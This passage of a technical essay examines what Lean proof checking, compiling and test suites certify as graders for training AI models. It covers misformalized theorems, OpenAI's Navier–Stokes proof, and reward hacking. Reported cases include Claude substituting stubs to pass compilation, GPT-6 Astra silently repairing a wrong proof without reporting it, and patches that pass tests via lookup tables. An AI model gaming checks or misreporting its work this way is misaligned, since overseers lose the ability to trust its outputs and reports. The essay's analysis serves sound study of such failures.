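The bet concerns a proof that experts study for two days. But in training, a policy may produce millions of proofs that no one reads, so developers need another way to notice that something has gone wrong.

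GasStationManager proposed including "canaries", statements that are known to be false. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker is faulty. Suppose 1% of 100,000 training statements are canaries, the policy makes 24 attempts at each, and one attempt in 10,000 finds an exploit. That gives 24,000 attempts on false statements, and the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^24,000 ≈ 91%

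If an exploit works once in a million attempts, the chance is only 2.4%, though it rises if training makes the exploit more common. The formula also ignores the possibility that a model uses the exploit only on statements that look true, in which case canaries won't catch it. Rute doubted that a language model would try very hard to prove something obviously false. GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may end up selecting for models that avoid canaries.

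He also tried having language models read the proofs. In May 2025 he showed DeepSeek's invalid proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both pointed to the unproved step. But another participant noticed that o3 also reported errors that didn't exist and Opus 4 missed real ones. Both models also called a different DeepSeek proof invalid, although Lean's checkers accepted it. Today's models would surely do better, but developers who used them to catch exploits would still be relying on a learned grader, with its own weak-grader problem, when they had chosen a proof checker to avoid relying on one.

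## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Even if nobody finds another fault in Lean, its kernel will still accept correct proofs of the wrong theorem. Someone has to translate each problem into Lean, and a small mistake can turn an open problem into a one-line exercise. In 2026, Lean users found such mistakes in formal versions of several of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raises a different difficulty. It appears to settle the official problem, but many experts think that problem was the wrong one to ask.

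### Three small traps

The whole numbers from zero up, which Lean calls ℕ, have no negatives, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero: 3 − 5 is 0. That makes it possible to prove that two different numbers have a difference of zero:

```
example : ∃ a b : ℕ, a ≠ b ∧ a - b = 0 :=
  ⟨0, 1, by decide, rfl⟩
```

The proof uses 0 and 1, which are different even though 0 − 1 is 0 in ℕ. The same convention can make a true claim false. For example, "n − 1 is less than n" holds for every integer but fails in ℕ at n = 0.

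Division has a similar convention. Lean's functions must return something for every input, and Mathlib's division returns 0 when the divisor is 0. So this equation, which has no solution in ordinary mathematics, has one in Lean:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Experienced users know these conventions and find them convenient. A translator who forgets them gets a different theorem, and Lean gives no warning.

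The last trap is contradictory hypotheses:

```
example (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : RiemannHypothesis := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

No number is both below 3 and above 5. The first tactic replaces the goal with False, and the second derives False from the two hypotheses. The kernel is right to accept this proof, because the theorem states only that the Riemann Hypothesis holds if such a number exists. The theorem statement is a vacuous specification, one so weak or contradictory that meeting it shows nothing useful. The contradiction is obvious here, but in a real statement it may be spread over a dozen definitions.

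### Famous problems, misstated

In January 2026, a Lean forum thread started by Freeman (2026), *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, discussed a public formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow can break down. The formal definition of a solution included the region where it holds. Whoever wrote the definition gave that region a default value, apparently thinking that it then couldn't be changed. But Lean lets users override defaults, and Mirek Olšák set the region to the empty set. An empty region has no points where the equations could fail, so he could extend any solution to later times and prove that no solution ever breaks down.

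He also proved that no solution lasts forever. The definition required a solution's lifetime to be an ordinary number, while the existence claim required it to be infinite. The two results should contradict each other, and neither proof needed any fluid dynamics. Tomas Skrivan, who had spotted both flaws, worried that an AI might find such a trick and slip it into the middle of a long, reasonable-looking proof.

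*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, apparently the same collection, documents what later reviews found:

- **P versus NP.** Because of an encoding mistake, every language was in NP. That makes P ≠ NP easy to prove, since no program at all can decide some languages.
- **Hodge conjecture.** The varieties (the geometric objects that the conjecture is about) had no points, so the statement was vacuously true. Repairing only this would have made it false, because of a second flaw.
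- **Yang–Mills.** One axiom was contradictory, so no physical theory could satisfy the definition. With that axiom fixed, a two-dimensional toy model satisfies it.

The collection's maintainers have withdrawn the last two as targets until someone rewrites them. Mathlib still lacks several concepts needed for a faithful statement of the Hodge conjecture.

### Measuring the errors

The most detailed audit comes from a Google DeepMind project that collects research problems in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,615 statements, including 1,029 open conjectures and 836 solved research problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations, about one for every seven statements, excluding the 622 that only test or support definitions. This ratio only approximates the error rate, because some statements may have needed several fixes and others probably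 still contain mistakes.

Firsching and colleagues sort the errors by cause. Sometimes the original text was clear but the translation was wrong, sometimes the text left out a condition that experts take for granted, and sometimes the text itself was mistaken. Two kinds of translation error, which they call misrepresentation and semantic errors, accounted for 83% of the fixes.

Erdős Problem 978 is an example of a missing condition. It asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If k is 3, the answer is trivially no, because only 1 and −1 have no prime divisors and f takes those values only finitely many times. The answer is also no if the (k − 2)th power of some prime divides every value of f. Several attempts to formalize the problem revealed these cases, and the informal version now excludes both.

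Experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and they increasingly use language models to compare it with the source. The project also encourages contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition. It then uses AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove the statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations rather than new mathematics.

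Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, on the project's version of Erdős Problem 124, which contained an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof happened not to use that hypothesis, so the result holds without it.

Older benchmarks have errors too. Aleph's developers corrected 28 statements in PutnamBench, about 4% of the total. But an audit by a prover is likely to miss statements that are slightly easier than intended, because they count as solved. Statements that are false or harder than intended attract attention when the prover fails.

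### What wrong statements do to training and scores

The damage depends on the type of mistake. A false statement mostly wastes computing time, because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. The model still learns some valid mathematics from a true statement that differs from the original.

Vacuous statements, whose hypotheses contradict each other, are worse. Looking for contradictions is a legitimate proof technique, but here it earns full reward whatever the conclusion says. The first attempt that finds the contradiction gets a large advantage in training, as any rare success does. If a model also writes the statements and is rewarded when they are provable, training will favour vacuous ones. The kernel's false acceptance rate would still be zero, because each proof does establish the theorem as written.

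On hard benchmarks, a few wrong statements can account for most of the reported successes. Suppose 10 of 100 open problems contain errors that make them easy, and a prover can solve those 10 and 2 of the other 90. It scores 12%, but 10 of its 12 "solutions" are spurious. On an easy benchmark where it could solve 90 problems without the errors, the same ten errors would barely matter. The risk on hard problems is why Firsching and colleagues have people inspect any claimed solution to an open conjecture. Errors that make statements unprovable lower the maximum score. If all 28 faulty PutnamBench statements had been unprovable, a perfect prover would have scored 95.8%.

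### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force such as gravity. The official text for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, accepts a proof of any of four statements. Leaving out some technical conditions, they are:

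| Case | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Periodic | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | Infinite | Smooth, chosen by the solver | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
| D | Periodic | Smooth, chosen by the solver | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |

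At least one of A and C must be true. If A fails, some flow breaks down with no force, and zero counts as a smooth force, so C holds. A formal statement of the form "A or C or B or D" is therefore trivial to prove, and the maintainers of the Millennium collection have had to remove such a statement more than once. A and C could also both be true, if flows break down only under particular nonzero forces.

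OpenAI claimed a proof of cases C and D on 8 September 2026. According to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company assigned different cases to different groups of AI agents. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. In the proof, the fluid begins at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster until its speed grows without limit, while its total energy stays finite.

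GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing the result in Lean and verifying it. OpenAI's published Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, covers both cases for every positive viscosity and comes with instructions for checking it with comparator. But the statements that comparator treats as trusted are in OpenAI's own repository, so somebody else still has to compare them with Fefferman's text. Members of the Lean community also ran independent kernels, but those can't check whether the statements match his text either.

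### The loophole

The more serious complaint is about case C itself. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (September 2026), writes that the model exploited a loophole in how the question was framed. Most experts want to know whether a fluid can break down by itself, but OpenAI's proof needs a force designed to cause the breakdown, unlike anything in nature. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem about the equations still open.

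About ten days after the announcement, three other mathematicians posted a proof that the breakdown disappears if the force is removed. According to Howlett, this means OpenAI's method can never settle the version without a force.

Calling case C a "loophole" is a little harsh, since Fefferman put it in the official text and OpenAI's researchers assigned it to their agents openly. Diego Córdoba, who developed the approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, points out that every fluid we know of is under some external force. Still, a solver who may prove any of several statements will tend to succeed on the one that leaves the most freedom, which may be the one people care about least. A faithful translation into Lean preserves this specification gap, which was already in the English statement.

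People also wanted to learn something from a solution, and that is not part of any formal statement. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but struggled to get any understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

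### The Lean proof and the written proof differ

There are two proofs, one in the manuscript and one in Lean code. Lean checked only the second, although Scientific American reported at the time that certification in Lean all but guaranteed the proof's correctness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and describes two places where they differ.

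The first is a bound on the solution φ of an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus and F is a smooth function. The manuscript bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean code needs m + 5. To see where the numbers come from, write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k:

- Taking m derivatives multiplies each wave by up to |k|^m.
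- Undoing N can multiply it by about |k| again.
- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like |k|^−(m+4).

The product is |k|^(m + 1 − m − 4) = |k|^−3. In two dimensions such a sum converges if the exponent is below −2, so the manuscript's count works. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent −4, which requires one more derivative. Its lemma is therefore weaker, but it can still be enough because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order.

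The second difference is larger. To show that two solutions must coincide, both proofs bound a term involving pressure. The manuscript's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses different inequalities. Neither bound obviously follows from the other.

None of this undermines the theorem, because the kernel checked the Lean proof against the Lean statement, and that proof doesn't have to resemble anything written in English. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They claim only that Lean hasn't ruled out an error in the manuscript, not that the manuscript contains one.

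A school-level example shows how a bad written proof can go unnoticed. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a "proof" that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and the code compiled. A model that works until Lean accepts the result has a strong incentive to repair the argument but no incentive to report the repair.

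So the mismatch matters mainly to people who use the written paper. Someone who uses the four-derivative bound in another problem relies on a lemma that Lean never checked and that needs ordinary peer review.

### Ways to check a statement

The usual advice is to have a trusted person write the statement before anyone tries to prove it. In Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Lean users discussed publishing "challenge files" for open problems, which contain only the statement and import only Mathlib. Fixing the statement in advance stops a prover from choosing a convenient theorem, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. People wrote the early Formal Conjectures entries entirely by hand, and the project still needed all those reviews. Timothy Chow added that famous conjectures are the easier case. A referee checking whether a lemma in a preprint matches its Lean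 version has no challenge file to consult.

Library definitions help because many people have already used them, and errors in a definition tend to show up when people try to prove familiar facts with it. But research problems often need concepts that Mathlib lacks. At the end of 2025, Formal Conjectures had over 4,000 lines of supporting material waiting to be moved into Mathlib.

A formal statement can also be checked by proving facts about it. The Millennium collection includes a proof that its Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to Mathlib's, and anyone who changes a statement is asked to include a test showing that the new version isn't trivially provable or refutable. Lean checks these proofs, so no learned grader is involved. As with the payroll rule, an equivalence proof is most useful when two people wrote the versions independently, and it doesn't detect a faulty definition that both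 versions rely on.

A learned model can also help test the formal statement without judging whether it is correct. The model searches for a suspiciously easy proof or disproof, Lean checks what it finds, and a person decides what the result means. A stronger prover improves this test, but the test helps little when the misstated problem is about as hard as the intended one.

Back-translation reintroduces a learned model, which turns the Lean statement into English so that someone can compare it with the original. This can be useful, as when researchers discovered how Aristotle had repaired ChatGPT's draft. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation back into English needs to be faithful just as much as the translation into Lean did. Given "a − b" in Lean, a model may well write "the difference between a and b", which is what the author meant but not what the code does.

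A second model can instead judge directly whether the two versions match. That model is a learned grader, and how much this matters depends on how people use its verdicts. Firsching and colleagues use Gemini to flag discrepancies for human review, so a false alarm wastes some of the reviewers' time and a missed discrepancy leaves things no worse than before. Bastounis and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra look for mismatches in OpenAI's proof, and it gave page and line numbers that they could check by hand.

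They also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. This result concerns the worst case, where just working out whether an expression makes sense can require solving a hard problem, so it doesn't prevent an expert from checking a particular theorem.

Checking every statement in a large training set by hand is impractical. If AlphaProof's developers used 80 million formal statements, a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 600 working years. Developers can run automatic tests, discard statements found to be false, and read a sample. For the rest, they have to trust the translating model or another model that grades its translations. If the translator is trained on that grader's approval, training again has the problem of a weak grader.

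## What compiling and type checking certify

Formal theorem statements take expert work to write, but every program in a typed language already has a modest specification in its types. A compiler can check these quickly, and the result holds for every input. A program that compiles is well formed, meaning that its text follows the language's grammar and its names refer to something, and well typed, meaning that it has no type mismatches. Neither property depends on the program's purpose, so the sorting function that returns an empty list compiles. In one recent experiment, 16% to 61% of the model-written programs that compiled failed their tests.

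### Progress and preservation

Robin Milner wrote in 1978 that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". He meant something narrow: such a program never reaches a state for which the language has no rule, such as adding a number to a function. The standard proof today follows Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen (1994), and textbooks divide it into two parts:

- Progress: if a program e has type T, then e is either a finished value or can take another step.
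- Preservation: if e has type T and takes a step to e′, then e′ also has type T.

Here is a small program running in a toy language, with its type at each step:

```
(if 2 < 5 then 10 else 20) + 1   : Nat
(if true then 10 else 20) + 1    : Nat
10 + 1                           : Nat
11                               : Nat
```

Progress guarantees that the program has a next step while it is unfinished. Preservation guarantees that the result of that step still has a type, so progress applies again, and the program never gets stuck. If the condition were 7 instead of 2 < 5, the program would get stuck, because no rule covers a number as a condition. The type checker rejects that version before it runs.

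A well-typed program may still run forever, and most soundness theorems allow it to stop with a clean error, such as a report of division by zero. They also don't guarantee the correct value. Someone who typed "10 + 2" instead of "10 + 1" would get 12 instead of 11, but the type would be the same.

Some popular languages aren't sound. TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, gave up soundness on purpose in exchange for convenience. This compiles even under its "strict" setting:

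```
const xs: number[] = [];
const x: number = xs[0];
```

The list is empty, so x is undefined when the program runs, although its type is "number". A separate setting, noUncheckedIndexedAccess, makes TypeScript reject the second line.

### Types that exclude more

Rust's types also keep track of memory. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through references. A value can have many read-only references at a time or a single one that allows changes, and no reference may outlive the value.

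```
let a = vec![1, 2, 3];
let b = a;
println!("{:?}", a);
```

The second line moves the list from a to b, so the compiler rejects the third. In ordinary Rust code, these rules prevent using freed memory, freeing memory twice, and data races, in which two threads access the same memory at once and at least one changes it. They don't prevent memory leaks, deadlocks or wrong answers.

Inside a block marked "unsafe", a programmer may also follow raw pointers and call C functions. The compiler still checks ordinary references there, but the programmer has to make sure the additional operations are valid. A mistake can corrupt memory that safe code elsewhere depends on.

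A refinement type is a type with a condition attached, such as "a whole number other than zero" for a divisor. The checker usually passes these conditions to an automatic solver. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) describes Bosque, a language whose types can carry explicit invariants, and argues that these invariants could guide a model as it writes code and provide feedback when the code fails.

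Dependent types can mention any value in the program, including the input. In Lean, the sorting function could have this type:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) :
    {ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs}
```

A sorting function's type can require it to return a list together with a proof that the list is sorted and is a permutation of the input. Returning the empty list then compiles only when the input is also empty. But somebody has to write the proof, and type checking the function now includes checking that proof.

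### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no checker can recognize every correct sorting function by itself. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what a program computes.

No checker can always tell whether a program sorts correctly. Given any program P and input x, one can write a program Q that first runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts its own input correctly. Q sorts correctly exactly when P stops on x, so a checker that could always judge programs like Q could also determine whether P stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

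So an automatic checker for such a property must reject some good programs, accept some bad ones, or sometimes give no answer. Sound type checkers reject some good programs. For example, `if true then 10 else "ten"` always gives 10, but many type checkers reject it because its two branches have different types. Test runners accept some bad programs, and a solver for refinement types may run out of time. A language model acting as the checker faces the same limit, however capable it is. Lean's kernel doesn't avoid this limit either, because it leaves finding a proof to whoever submits the program.

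### Forcing a model to write well-typed code

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a checker can intervene before the program is finished. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that decides whether a partial TypeScript program can still become a well-typed one. If the model's next token makes that impossible, the checker discards it and the model picks another.

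In one example, the model has written "parseInt(num". The variable num is a number but parseInt requires text, so the checker blocks a comma or a closing bracket and accepts ".toString()", which converts the number to text.

The experiments covered six open models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. About 94% of the compiler errors were type errors, so checking grammar alone would have helped little. When models wrote solutions from scratch, type checking removed 75% of the compiler errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed the tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms. The strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval.

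The method could have added at most 2.7 percentage points on HumanEval, because only 17 of the 636 attempts had failed to compile. Across both collections, it got 21 programs to compile, but 6 of them were still wrong.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, retested the method and found that it made results worse. Qwen passed the tests on 82.3% of HumanEval attempts without the checker and 72.3% with it. An important difference between the experiments is that Biagiola and colleagues applied the checker to every attempt, while Mündler and colleagues used it only when a model's first attempt failed to compile.

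The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so it blocks some valid programs, such as those that call a function before defining it. When the checker blocks a model's likely continuation, the model may produce code it would rarely write, and sometimes it keeps generating text until time runs out. Constraining models with a complete checker that covered only grammar improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incompleteness is thus more harmful here than in proof checking, where a rejected proof wastes one attempt but doesn't distort the next.

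The same experiment shows how often code that compiles is still wrong. These are the HumanEval results without the checker, at the least random setting. The last column is based on the assumption that every program that passed its tests also compiled.

| Model | Compiled | Passed the tests | Share of compiling programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 91.8% | 35.7% | 61% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% | 50.3% | 46% |
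| Gemma-2 9B | 92.6% | 58.4% | 37% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 98.3% | 70.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 98.3% | 74.8% | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 98.1% | 82.3% | 16% |

All six models get more than 90% of their programs to compile, so the compile rate hardly separates the best model from the worst. These models are old and the problems are easy. Today's models would surely fail fewer of these tests, but harder tasks leave more room for code that compiles but does the wrong thing.

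### The compiler as a grader

Compiler messages are useful as advice. *PROBE* (2026) reports that showing models the compiler's feedback raised the share of passing programs by an average of 5 percentage points, and that models made good use of Rust's detailed messages.

Using the compiler as the only source of reward is riskier. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to build small web apps. In one run, the reward came only from the compiler and a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. The share of apps that compiled and rendered without errors rose to about 74%, but many of the gains came from apps that showed a blank page. The model had learned to write a header and a few labelled inputs, followed by repeated or placeholder text.

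This result came from a single run with a small model, but the incentive doesn't depend on model size. If a serious attempt compiles half the time and an empty skeleton compiles every time, the skeleton gets twice the average reward. Yang and colleagues restored the quality of the apps by adding a language model that read the code and judged whether it did the task, which meant relying on a learned grader again.

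Most developers therefore reward compilation only as a first step. In *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), a model that recovers source code from machine code receives a larger reward if its code compiles, then runs, then behaves correctly. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also checks first whether the Rust code compiles, then combines the result with a trained model's score for the reasoning. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa et al., 2026) turns compiler errors and failing tests into repair exercises. Its best model solved 45.2% of 26 C++ tasks in the first round and 61.5% after seeing test feedback once.

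*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes rewarding a coding agent for each reduction in the number of errors. Suppose each error is worth one point. Going from five errors to two earns three points, and putting the three errors back loses those points, so the agent can't gain points by breaking code and repairing it. But it can also earn three points by deleting the function that contains the errors. The paper therefore proposes this reward as a supplement to one for completing the task.

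### Ways to satisfy the compiler without doing the work

Deleting the function is the crudest trick. Most languages have deliberate exceptions to their type rules that are just as easy to use. TypeScript's "any" type is compatible with nearly everything, so this compiles:

```
function sort(xs: number[]): number[] {
  return "sorted" as any;
}
```

A Rust function whose body is just `todo!()` compiles whatever its return type, and the program stops with an error if it calls the function. This is consistent with soundness, because stopping with an error doesn't count as going wrong.

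In TypeScript projects, coding agents use `any` and other features that bypass type checks more often than human developers do. Some of these uses are legitimate. The agents in *AgenticTyper* (2026), for example, add types to old code and insert a comment that suppresses an error when they can't fix it without changing what the program does. If the error is a real bug, the comment marks it for human review. After each edit, a separate check compares the generated JavaScript with the original and warns the agent if the edit changed the program's behaviour.

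Stricter settings block many of these routes, though none excludes the empty-list sort. TypeScript's strict mode still allows an explicit "any", but linters can ban it along with suppression comments. Rust's linter can ban "todo!()", and one line at the top of a package makes the compiler reject all unsafe blocks in it. Developers need to keep such settings where the policy can't edit them.

### Bugs in compilers

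Compilers also contain bugs, so anyone who runs a compiled program has to trust the translation to machine code as well as the type check. In 2011, John Regehr's group at the University of Utah published results from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. The researchers built each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

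CompCert did much better. Its developers had used a proof assistant to prove that its main translation stages preserve a program's behaviour. Csmith found errors in parts that the proof didn't cover, but none in the proved middle stages after six years of processor time.

By 2020, YARPGen, a newer test-program generator from Regehr and researchers at Intel, had found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler. In 2022, David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé analysed where the verified compiler CompCert could still go wrong, such as in its formal models of C and the processor. Type checkers have bugs too. In 2024, a project called cve-rs caused memory errors in Rust without any unsafe blocks by exploiting a compiler bug that users had reported in 2015.

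A policy rewarded only for code that compiles has little incentive to look for bugs like these, since writing "todo!()" is much easier. The bugs matter more when the reward also requires the program to run correctly or avoid unsafe code.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

The largest public example of a model working with a compiler checking its output is the translation of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it had crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he translated it into Rust in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at once, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it, so he isn't a neutral source. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude Code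 program, which confirmed that Anthropic ships the new version.

Several kinds of check found problems along the way:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | About 16,000 errors |
| First attempts to build and start Bun | Linking errors, then an immediate crash |
| Other copies of Claude reviewing each change | Memory errors and other bugs in code that compiled |
| Existing test suite | 972 failing test files at the start |
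| Use after the merge | 19 known regressions, all since fixed |

The compiler errors made a good to-do list, which the copies of Claude divided among themselves. But when the task was to get everything to compile, Claude began substituting stubs for functions that had errors. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

The reviewers caught one bug that Rust's guarantees don't cover. Bun called a C library to close a connection, which the library does after a short delay. Rust freed the connection's memory immediately because its owner had gone out of scope, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. Safe Rust prevents both errors, but the compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer. At the time of Sumner's account, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks, mostly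 single lines that deal with C or C++.

The new version fixes 128 bugs in the last release written in Zig. Rust's automatic clean-up fixed some of the memory leaks among them, but the team also improved its leak detection and tested its parsers with huge numbers of generated inputs.

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig's "assert" runs the code inside its brackets in every build, while Rust's "debug_assert!" and the code inside it are left out of release builds. In one place, that code included a step the development server needed. Debug builds worked, so the fault was easy to miss. Another regression occurred because Claude had written 64 as a placeholder where the original code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.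 The compiler did not flag the error because both values are valid integers.

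## What passing tests certifies

Bun's test suite caught hundreds of failures in code that the Rust compiler had accepted, yet 19 regressions got past both. Passing a test suite is evidence about untested inputs only if the tester chose the test inputs in the right way and the program's author couldn't adapt to them. Those conditions often don't hold. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added better tests to a leading coding benchmark and found that about a fifth of the solutions that had passed were wrong.

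### A hundred passes

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs that occur in real use, and a tester draws N of those inputs at random. The chance that all N pass is

(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−pN)

If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/N, this chance is below δ. So after a clean run, the tester can say with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / N

With 100 inputs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the failure rate is at most about 3%.

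The bound assumes that the program existed before the tester drew the inputs, and that nobody picked it because it passed. A program that fails on 10% of inputs passes 100 random tests about once in 38,000 tries. Among a million such programs, about 27 would pass, and a search that keeps whatever passes would find them. If someone uses the tests to select from M candidates, the chance that any bad one slips through is at most M times as large, and the bound becomes

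p ≤ ln(M/δ) / N

For a million candidates and 100 tests, the bound is about 17%. Since M appears only inside a logarithm, correcting for selection takes fairly few extra tests. About 560 random tests, instead of 100, would bring the bound back to 3%.

If the policy can read the tests, M has to count every program it could have written. There are 2^8,000 possible programs of 1,000 bytes, and getting the bound on the failure rate down to 3% for all of them would take about 185,000 tests. With 100 tests, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The policy could pass all 100 with a program that only looks up the expected answers in a table.

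Neither bound holds for hand-picked tests, because they are not drawn at random from real use. Hand-picked tests can still be better at finding faults. If a program mishandles only 29 February, 100 random dates will miss the fault 93% of the time, while a programmer who has seen leap-year bugs before will test that date first. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from her passed tests, since the program may fail on common inputs that she didn't think of. Almost all the test suites that developers use to grade models are hand-picked.

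### Lines, mutants and behaviours

Programmers usually judge hand-written tests by their coverage. This function is meant to charge 5 euros for delivery, or nothing on orders of 50 euros or more:

```
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

Line coverage is the share of lines that run during the tests. Two tests, one with an order of 80 and one with an order of 20, run every line here and cover both outcomes.

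Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes to the program to create faulty versions called mutants. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Changing ">=" to ">" produces a mutant that passes both tests but overcharges an order of exactly 50. A third test using an order of 50 would catch it.

Behavioural coverage is the share of required behaviours that the tests check. Suppose the shop also wanted customers always to pay for delivery on foreign orders. The function has no code for this, so the other two scores can still be perfect because there is no line to run or mutate. Someone has to list the requirements to measure behavioural coverage, since no tool can extract them from the program.

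Yu and colleagues give a real example in which a faulty line of code ran and the test still passed. A change to the web framework Django needed to convert database passwords to text before passing them on. The project's test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. Those patches fail a test that uses a number as the password.

### Tests that accept wrong code

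Much of the evidence about weak tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes tests that the project's developers wrote. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset that software engineers screened.

Researchers have known for years that wrong code can pass a benchmark's tests. In 2023, EvalPlus added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval and MBPP and exposed wrong solutions that had passed the original ones. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 passing SWE-bench patches. Discarding those that had passed because of weak tests or leaked solutions cut one agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

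More recent audits are much larger. Yu and colleagues retested 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's original tests. They had models write tests for code the original tests didn't reach, then write plausible but wrong patches, and then tests to reject those. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

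*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes separate tests for each solution. One model lists what the task requires, looks for a requirement that the patch may violate, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference patch (the known correct solution) passes it and the suspect patch fails. A second model then checks that the task really required the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, the method refuted 1,545 (34.4%). In one refuted attempt, the official test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another. The patch made the file smaller by cutting off the end, so no program could decompress it.

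These audits also rely on models to decide what a task requires or which patches are equivalent, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But if the reference patch passes a test and the suspect patch fails it, that is still solid evidence that the two differ.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested whether models could write patches that pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the problem. With the same tests and test runner, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. The weak-grader problem therefore also occurs with a mechanical checker. Some of the patches differed from the reference patch only in ways the bug report doesn't mention. Counting only tasks where the difference appeared on an input from the report, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%.

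Wrong fixes have also ended up in training data. Rajan ran 873 of the solutions that developers had used to train a coding model, all of which had passed their tests. On an input described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference. A model classified about a third of those cases, or 6.9% of the total, as real errors and the rest as mostly harmless, but no person reviewed its classifications. One of the wrong fixes checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a table.

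### Tests that reject correct code

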